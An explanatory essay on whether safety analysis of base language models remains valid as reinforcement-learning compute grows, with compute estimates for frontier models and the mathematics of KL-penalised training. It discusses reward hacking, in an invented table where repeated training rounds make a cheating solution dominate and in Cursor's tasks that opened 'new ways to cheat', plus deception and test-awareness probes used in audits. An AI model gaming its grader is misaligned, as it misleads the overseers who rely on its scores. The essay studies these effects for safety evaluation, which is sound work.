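# Growing reinforcement-learning compute and the reliability of safety analysis done on base models

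## What base-model safety analysis is and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Later stages turn it into a chatbot, a coding agent or a system that works through a mathematics problem before answering.

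Base-model safety analysis studies a model before further training to learn about the finished model. Researchers test what the base model can do, look for the concepts it represents internally, and sample the characters it can play. They then use the results to help judge the finished model. A growing part of the further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Conclusions about the base model are not guaranteed to hold after further training.

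### One prompt through the stages

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues the text as if completing a web page. It gives George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and details of the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, replies that Bush was president, adds his dates in office, and stops.

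Lambert prints only these two ends. What happens in between is easy enough to sketch from the training methods.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and question answering. After mid-training like this, a model should more often follow the sentence about 2006 directly with an answer, though it is still only continuing text.

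In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair prompts with good answers and train the network to reproduce the answers token by token. Here the pair would be the sentence and a short reply, and the model would mostly learn the format, which is to answer the question and then end.

In RL, the model makes its own attempt at an answer, called a rollout, and a grader scores the whole attempt. The grader may be a second network trained on people's choices between answers, which pushes replies toward the tone people like. It may also be a program that checks for the right name. Nearly every attempt at a question this easy passes the check, so training changes the weights little. Most attempts at hard mathematics or long coding tasks fail at first, so training can change the weights much more. Many developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO) between SFT and RL. DPO trains on pairs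 of preferred and rejected answers, without new attempts by the model. SFT, DPO and RL are together called post-training.

Researchers disagree about whether mid-training is part of making the base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, normally with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, likewise treat it as an intermediate stage with its own data and compute. Lambert counts it as part of post-training. The Olmo team counts it as part of making the base model, and their mid-training mix deliberately includes instruction data and written-out reasoning. The weights they publish as Olmo 3 Base are therefore not a base model in the strict sense, and a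 researcher who finds assistant-like behaviour in them can't attribute it to web text alone.

### Why study a model that nobody deploys

Base-model safety analysis is attractive in practice because if a result holds for every model built on a base, researchers need to obtain it only once. Ettinger and colleagues built three families on the same base: Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly; and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which is trained with RL directly from the base. Lambert compares a base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team keeps for a season while improving everything else around it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

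A base model also stays the same while researchers work on it, whereas post-training keeps changing during development. The Olmo team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times, with different learning rates and other settings, before choosing a result.

The analysis also depends on access to model weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists model families for which anyone can download the base weights and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from later training stages, including OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can run the same test on these models at each stage. Many other models don't allow this. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, and for closed commercial models, usually only the developer can make the comparison.

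Besides being convenient, base-model safety analysis relies on the assumption that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put in. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory. He thinks it is likely to remain correct only for lighter post-training recipes, and frontier developers are moving away from those.

### Capability, representation, disposition

A capability finding is a claim about what a model can or cannot do. The most important ones for safety are negative findings that the model fails at some dangerous task even under strong prompting. Strong prompting of a base model takes some skill because the model doesn't follow instructions, so the evaluator has to write a document whose natural continuation is the answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant that gets a base model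 to act as a rudimentary assistant. If an evaluator uses a prompt like that to ask for a working cyberattack and gets nothing usable, the result is a negative capability finding.

Findings like these are used in safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, an idea they take from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rest on inability, meaning that the system is safe because it stays below certain capability thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this approach to cyberattacks. The case starts from the broad claim that the system gives attackers no meaningful help, then splits it into narrower claims until test results can support each one directly. The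 template also asks for "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim. One fairly obvious defeater is that the tests were run on a different set of weights from the ones now in use.

A representation finding is about a network's activations, the long list of numbers each layer computes as the model reads text. Many recognisable concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these activations. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a direction for truthfulness by feeding a model true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Such a direction can be used as a probe, a simple classifier that detects one property from the activations, in this case by measuring how far they point along the direction. Researchers can build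 a deception probe the same way, from honest and deceptive text. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the company's alignment audits include monitoring probes for deception and for awareness of being tested. An audit here means an examination of a particular model, by its developer or by outsiders, for dangerous abilities, hidden aims or other unsafe behaviour.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small, separate network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary, which it builds during training. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for by reading the text that activates it. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once, so it can show which features a base model and its descendant share and which belong to only one of them.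 Marks and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a base model typically work well on the post-trained one. But they caution that the features that survive from pretraining may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers using current tools would overestimate how much has survived.

A disposition finding describes how a model tends to behave when several behaviours are open to it. For a base model, that largely means which characters, or personas, it plays and what they do. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests this directly by giving base models the beginning of a harmful prompt and measuring how they complete it. It repeats the test after instruction tuning and again after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Testing at all three stages takes more work than testing once, but it requires no assumptions about what carries over.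 According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training mainly picks out and refines one character from the base model's repertoire. If this is right, base-model dispositions are valuable evidence about the post-trained model.

### The transfer assumption

Anyone who cites a base-model result in an argument about a deployed system relies on a step that often goes unstated. Choose a test and score it so that higher is more reassuring. Call the base model's score m(base), the score of the model after RL m(RL), and the loss one can accept ε. The assumption is then

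m(RL) ≥ m(base) − ε

with the same test, the same scoring, and ε chosen before anyone looks at the second number. A base-model finding transfers if this holds. The inequality runs in one direction because a safety argument suffers only when things get worse: an inability finding breaks if the model becomes able, and survives if the model becomes clumsier.

Du and colleagues' truthfulness probe shows that whether a finding transfers can depend on the standard used. They trained the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and applied it to the Instruct version. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy never fell by more than 0.74 percentage points relative to the base model, and on statements about cities it rose from 81 to 96 per cent. The finding therefore transfers if the standard allows a one-point drop. Another standard is whether the old probe does as well as a new one trained on the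 Instruct model, and on statements about animals it is 2.3 points less accurate. That gap hardly matters for a claim about where a network represents truth and falsehood, but if it carried over to real use, a monitor used on a million conversations would make some 23,000 more mistakes.

### How the findings come apart

After the same training, one base-model finding can still hold while another fails, even when both are of the same kind. Du and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests to look for a refusal direction in the same pair of models. The Instruct model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations lowered that to 1 per cent, while removing the direction found in the base model lowered it only to 95 per cent.

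Taken alone, that result is weaker than it looks. The base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests to begin with, and removing the direction lowered that to 17 per cent, so there was little effect to transfer. The reverse experiment is better evidence. Adding the base direction made the base model refuse 59 per cent of harmless requests, but the Instruct model refused only 8 per cent. The direction had mostly stopped working after post-training, even though truthfulness carried over almost unchanged in the same model.

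A concept can also survive while the behaviour attached to it changes. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "wait" and tries another approach. They ran text containing backtracking through the reasoning model's base model and extracted a direction from the activations shortly before each change of approach. Adding that direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations never had that effect. The directions extracted from the two models were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical), so the models seem to share a representation but use it differently. An auditor who had catalogued the direction in the base model would have correctly reported that it existed but wrongly predicted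 its later effect. The study covered one 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's output, so it shows that such a change can happen but is not direct evidence about RL.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment on dispositions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user proposes a coin flip. If it lands heads, the model will work out a dice probability, and if it lands tails, it will write code to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The text breaks off just before the user gives the result. The finished model continues with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, even though it is completing the user's words. Across fifty variants of the prompt, the base model typically splits about evenly, so someone who had tested only the base model would have reported no preference. The comparison does not separate the effect of RL from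 that of the rest of post-training.

The same authors cite conflicting results on capability. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire the skill from scratch. A finding that the base model lacked the skill would probably still have held after training in the first case, but not in the second.

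### How much reinforcement learning is "much"?

Most of these experiments used small models, or post-training that was light by current standards. Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training will make models less like their base models. They also report the impression, not a measurement, that their persona account's predictions did not get worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

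Testing the expectation requires a measure of how much RL a model has had. The obvious one is RL share, which is RL compute divided by the sum of pretraining and RL compute. Another is how far the model's outputs have moved, which researchers usually express as KL divergence. This compares the probabilities that two models assign to what comes next in the same text. It is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as the later model assigns more probability to outputs that were unlikely under the earlier one. In the coin experiment, moving from an even split to 88 to 1 in favour of heads gives a divergence of about 0.9 bits, where 1 bit would mean that the model always chose heads. In practice, researchers average the divergence over many texts, and a low average can hide a large shift on a rare and dangerous prompt.

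The two measures needn't agree. A developer could use a lot of compute on competition mathematics and barely change how the model talks about anything else. Even the same RL training can affect similar models differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differ only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and safety-related text for the other. After SFT, the model trained on safety text refused harmful requests no more often than the other. Both then went through the same RL on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle unrelated to safety, and the model trained on safety text kept far more of its refusals. Neither a refusal test before RL nor the amount of compute used would have revealed this difference. It is therefore unclear whether transfer depends on how much RL a developer does and, if so, which measure of the amount matters.

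## How much reinforcement learning frontier models receive

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, so outsiders usually have to estimate its share of a commercial model's training compute. A short calculation gives both this estimate and the amount of RL needed to match the compute of a modern pretraining run.

### Calculating the RL share

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Let N be the number of active parameters, the weights the network uses to process one token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N is far smaller than their total number of weights. Running the network on one token takes about 2N FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more, so each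 pretraining token takes about 6N FLOP.

A rollout token costs more because the model has to write the text before it can train on it. Writing takes 2N and training takes 6N, which makes 8N. With D pretraining tokens and T rollout tokens,

RL share = 8NT / (6ND + 8NT)

N cancels out, and the share reaches 50 per cent (parity) when T is three-quarters of D.

Pretraining a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would use as much compute after about 11 trillion rollout tokens, or 225 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each. The parameter count and pretraining token count are close to those that Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

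The formula leaves out several things, including attention, the step in which the model processes the earlier text before writing the next token. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, which matters for rollouts much longer than 50,000 tokens. FLOP is also a poor measure of the resources attention uses. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that attention during generation mostly involves fetching data from memory, with comparatively little arithmetic.

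The formula also assumes that the developer trains on every rollout. Many RL methods learn from differences in score between attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt gets the same score provides no training signal, and the developer may discard those attempts. If the developer discards half of all rollouts, the compute per trained token rises from 8N to 10N. Parity in the example then requires 18 trillion generated tokens, of which the model trains on 9 trillion.

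Hardware utilisation probably makes the biggest difference to cost. Chips never reach their peak speed, and they fall further short when generating text than when training on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 per cent of peak and RL 5 to 20 per cent, though its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10 per cent. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, if pretraining and RL used equal FLOP, RL would take two-thirds of their combined chip time. The meaning of a claim that RL used "half the compute" therefore depends on whether compute is measured in operations or chip-hours.

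Finally, RL share covers only the run that produced the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs made up about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Leaving out the other spending makes sense when asking whether base-model findings transfer, because an abandoned experiment doesn't change the released model's weights.

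### Statements and estimates since 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, reports an early and much-cited estimate by Ege Erdil that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives almost the same FLOP figure for R1's base model, which has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI puts the RL compute at about 20 per cent of pretraining compute, or about 17 per cent of the two combined.

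That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players". He added that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Benchmark scores have been a poor guide to RL compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, but Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's figure of 140,000 GPU-hours that its RL used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the estimate is below 0.01 per cent. Its RL run had 90 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems, or about 46,000 rollouts. Both models were first given supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by stronger models, so they acquired some of the results of another developer's RL by imitation. An RL share calculated only from their own training leaves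 out that developer's RL compute.

When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1, but the chart did not give absolute amounts. Epoch AI takes the chart to show only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on it had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved a quarter of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A model with that little training in total could hardly have done so.

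From these clues, Epoch AI projected in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from roughly R1's level, it would catch up by about 2026 with the largest training runs, which already used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining, the first sign that the two were converging. The comparison came from the company itself, but the chart leaves open exactly what xAI counted.

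Other developers seem to have been far behind. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5 per cent of pretraining at release. They think Google increased it for Gemini 3 but that it remained small compared with other laboratories'. They put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5 per cent. They don't explain how they arrived at these numbers, so it is hard to judge their reliability. They also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base, GPT-4o. If they are right, anyone relying on an analysis of that base would have needed it to stay accurate through repeated increases in RL over about eighteen months.

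Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has clearly reported that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the base. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced that the coding model was made by scaling RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least about 5 per cent of the pretraining compute. The two models would be a good test of transfer, since they share a base and differ mainly in the amount of RL.

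Composer 2 followed in March, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor employee Lee Robinson gave a rough split between the base model and Cursor's own work, but reports of it differ. Digital Applied reports that the base accounted for a quarter of the compute and Cursor's work for the other three quarters. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* says instead that a quarter of "the pretraining" came from the base. Digital Applied's version fits better with what Cursor later published about the next model.

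That model, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026. Writers often repeat that 85 per cent of its compute went to Cursor's own training, a figure from Cursor's product page, which describes that share as "additional training and RL". Build Fast with AI (2026) presents it all as post-training, but that share also includes continued pretraining, also called mid-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the optimiser used for that stage, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a newsletter article, confirms that the model, like Composer 2, was further pretrained on code and then trained with RL.

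Cursor's RL therefore accounts for at most 85 per cent of the total compute. If continued pretraining made up half of Cursor's share, RL would be 42.5 per cent of the total, which is short of parity. The base model's low share is less surprising given that Moonshot had already paid for pretraining. A company that starts from a free base can spend its whole budget on later training, so very high RL shares may appear first at companies like Cursor.

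Converted to a share of total compute, the record looks like this:

| Model | Share of total compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | RL about 17% | Estimate reported by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | RL below 0.01% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Post-training probably below 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | RL about 50% | Chart shown by xAI |
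| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Post-training above 50% | Statement by Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Continued pretraining and RL 85% | Statement by Cursor |

On this evidence, Epoch AI's projection was about right for xAI and wrong, or at least too early, for Google and Alibaba. Composer 1.5 supports the projection less than it might seem, because Epoch AI projected when RL would reach the scale of the world's largest training runs, whereas Cursor compared RL with the pretraining of one base model.

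Developers are now applying heavy RL to larger models. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times the total compute. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), renamed its tool Grok Build. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that Grok 4.5 is the first model the two companies built together.

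### What limits further growth

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a small share of it. A developer that raises RL compute from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases the total by about 9 per cent. If RL compute already equals pretraining compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and raises RL's share to 91 per cent. Whether any developer will spend that much depends on how much the extra RL improves its models.

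Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to make the returns predictable. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and they found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, writes the curve as

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

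Here C is RL compute, r₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In an invented example, a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. It scores 40 per cent at 10,000 hours, about 56 at 100,000 and just under 60 at a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points and the second adds about 3.

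When performance levels off as RL compute grows, a developer can raise the level it can reach, for example by using a larger model. In the study, a larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

The largest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run and correctly predicted the second half, which is good evidence that the curve can forecast results when compute doubles. But at the chip speed and utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's model, 100,000 GPU-hours is about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the largest pretraining runs of early 2025, and the same curve may not continue that far. The test problems also came from the same distribution as the training problems, so the curve forecasts performance on the trained task,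 not refusals, honesty or other properties that a safety analyst might have measured in the base model.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that RL scales badly even before it nears a ceiling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reasoning and replies to it. Ord starts from two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times the compute to think with raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while training it with 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in thinking compute, and climbing from 20 to 80 through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also argues that RL helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so the developer pays once for training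 and again whenever someone uses the model.

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, doing so often looks cheaper than more RL. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change how much performance improves with compute. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one, although at far smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little.

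Epoch AI says the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks that earlier versions could not do with any amount of thinking time, a benefit that is not measured by comparing two slopes on one test.

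Another partial explanation, which Ord and his critics have discussed, is that rollouts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. The slope would then look poor even if the model learned as much from each step.

Epoch AI seems right that there is too little data to support a figure like 10,000. But Ord's broader point about cost doesn't depend on the exact figure. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further requires a large increase in the total budget, which would have to be justified even for a more efficient method.

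Developers may run out of RL tasks before they run out of money. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel explain. A coding task, for example, needs a working copy of some software, a problem to solve and tests that grade the solution. The SWE-rebench project builds these tasks automatically from past changes to public code. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the tests that already passed still pass. Of 450,000 candidate changes, fewer than one in twenty (21,336) became tasks.

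According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its later model V3.2. Spread over that many tasks, the 225 million rollouts in the parity example would come to about 9,100 attempts per task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that makes one group of attempts at each task and never trains on it again. With groups of 16, a size chosen only for illustration, reaching parity this way would take about 14 million different tasks.

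Tasks also become less useful as a model learns to solve them. Cursor reports that its model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model is asked to rebuild it, with the program's own tests as the grader. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, though some of them gave the model new ways to cheat.

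Tasks outside code and mathematics can be much more expensive. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a replica website for training web-browsing agents costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A large developer can still afford these websites and can reuse them for later models. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding problem 64 times for almost nothing. RL will probably keep growing fastest where answers are cheap to check.

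### Where the base model ends

All these shares depend on a clear line between pretraining and later training. That line was already hard to draw for Olmo 3, whose published base model was trained on instruction data during mid-training, and larger developers are blurring it further.

Mid-training has become a large stage of training. Kourabi and Patel report that Meta used a trillion tokens to mid-train a recent coding model, ten times as many as were used for Olmo 3, and they guess that OpenAI uses five to ten times more than Meta. They also say that when a new OpenAI model has knowledge of more recent events, this comes from further mid-training on the existing base. Two models built on the same base may therefore start RL from different weights.

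Cursor uses the term even more loosely, applying it to two models in one training process. The Composer 2 report calls Kimi K2.5 the base model, then says that continued pretraining, mostly on code, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning serve "to provide a base model" for RL. The same report lists scores for Kimi K2.5 as a coding agent, so the public model of that name has evidently had post-training. Some of the compute that Cursor attributes to the base could therefore have gone to Moonshot's RL.

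Mid-training also affects what RL achieves later. Cursor's researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after RL. With only three data points the relationship is rough, but it suggests that some of a model's improvement under RL depends on training that is counted as non-RL compute when RL's share is calculated.

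The two stages mix most directly when developers reuse old rollouts. Kourabi and Patel report that developers save rollouts, including tool calls and their results, and use them in the mid-training of later models, which then go through RL. In compute accounts, the reused text is counted as ordinary next-token training at 6N FLOP per token, even though an earlier model produced it during RL.

A base model trained on millions of rollouts from an earlier model may already behave like an agent, and tests of it could predict the finished model's behavior better than tests of a base trained only on web text. But if researchers found that this base had a habit of looking for loopholes in the grader, for example, they could no longer assume that the habit came from human writing. Comparing this base with the finished model would also measure only the effects of the latest round of RL, because the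 effects of earlier rounds would be present in both.

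## How reinforcement learning moves a model away from its base

RL share measures compute, so it is only a rough guide to how much the model changed. Researchers have looked for the change more directly in a model's outputs, the information that training supplies, and the weights.

### What a KL penalty allows

Many RL methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood when RL began. Take a single prompt. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model produces output x, π(x) the probability that the model in training produces it, and r(x) the reward. The aim of training is to maximise

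J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over outputs from the model being trained. The constant β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference.

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best possible solution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes it with β shown explicitly:

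π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that also covers an agent's whole sequence of actions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence used to update it.

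Suppose β is 0.1 and one output earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, training multiplies the odds of that output by 22,000. This raises its probability to about 0.96 if its base probability was 0.001, but only to about 0.00002 if it was a billionth. Making an output almost certain incurs a KL penalty of about β ln(1/p), where p is its base probability. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.001 and 2.1 when p is a billionth, and only the second exceeds the reward of 1.

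Under these conditions, samples from the base model are a good indication of how the trained model will behave. A researcher who drew a few thousand samples would probably see the output that later becomes common and miss the one that stays rare. The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs that earn the same reward. If a base model solves a task honestly a million times as often as it cheats, and the grader scores both equally, the ratio is still a million to one after training.

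During a long run, however, a developer can reset the reference by replacing it with the current model. The penalty then measures distance from a model that RL has already changed. After one reset and a second round of training with the same β, the output that started with a probability of one in a billion reaches about 0.33. A second reset and a third round raise it above 0.999. In general, n complete rounds at strength β produce the same output distribution as one round at β/n. Knowing that a run used a KL penalty is therefore little help in judging how far the model could move, unless one also knows β and the number of resets.

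Extra rounds can also change which behaviour comes out on top. In an invented example, a partial solution to a task has a base probability of 0.001 and earns half marks, while a cheat has a base probability of a billionth and earns full marks. With β still at 0.1 and a reset between rounds, the formula gives:

| | Partial solution | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| After one round | 13% | 0.002% |
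| After two rounds | 94% | 2% |
| After three rounds | 23% | 77% |

Someone who tested the model after two rounds would see it cheat in one attempt out of fifty, but after a third round it would usually cheat.

The formula describes the end point of training that reaches the optimum, which real training may not do. RL reinforces outputs that the model produces, and an output with a probability of one in a billion has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing at least once in the 225 million rollouts of the parity example. Training could therefore miss the cheat. It could also approach the cheat gradually, if the model first learned a related behaviour that made cheating more likely.

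### Training without a penalty

Some recipes have no KL penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the RL method DAPO as the case where β is zero. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a relative of R1 that went straight from the base model to RL, was trained with a penalty, while Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a smaller maths and coding model, was not. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't limit how much the probability of a rewarded output can rise, however rare that output was in the base model.

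DAPO uses clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability relative to the model that generated the rollouts. Zhu and colleagues show that clipping keeps the KL divergence of each small step low. But clipping doesn't pull the model back toward its base, so the distance from the base can keep growing over many steps. While changes are small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a hundred equal steps in one direction produce about 10,000 times the divergence of a single step. Real steps partly cancel out, so they produce less divergence than this.

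*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model's KL divergence from the base model reaches a chosen threshold.

Training on the model's own outputs also limits how far it moves. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10 per cent of attempts, using one method in 9 per cent and another in 1 per cent. If training removes the failures and keeps the successes in proportion, the model will use the first method 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all models that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. It also proves that RL converges to the closest successful solution even without a penalty for moving away, but only under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do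 not generally meet.

Even the closest solution can be far from the starting model. If that model succeeds with probability p, the distance is log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 3 bits for a task it solves one time in ten, 10 bits for one in a thousand and 30 bits for one in a billion. The same amount of RL compute might therefore move a model much further from its base if the developer keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones, as Cursor does, than if the developer makes the model more reliable at tasks the base already solves half the time.

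### One bit per rollout

RL supplies far less information than pretraining. A pass/fail grade provides at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. In pretraining, picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord therefore estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

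In the parity example, the model reads 15 trillion tokens of text and then produces 225 million rollouts. The text supplies roughly 45 trillion bits and the grader at most 225 million, or 28 megabytes, so RL uses as much compute as pretraining but supplies at most 1/200,000 of the information. The grader reaches that maximum only if the model passes half the time, because a more predictable result is less informative. At a pass rate of 10 per cent, a rollout carries about 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent about 0.08. *bits per sample*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, combines the two problems in one equation, in which bits per FLOP equals samples per FLOP times bits per sample, and both factors are low for most of RL training.

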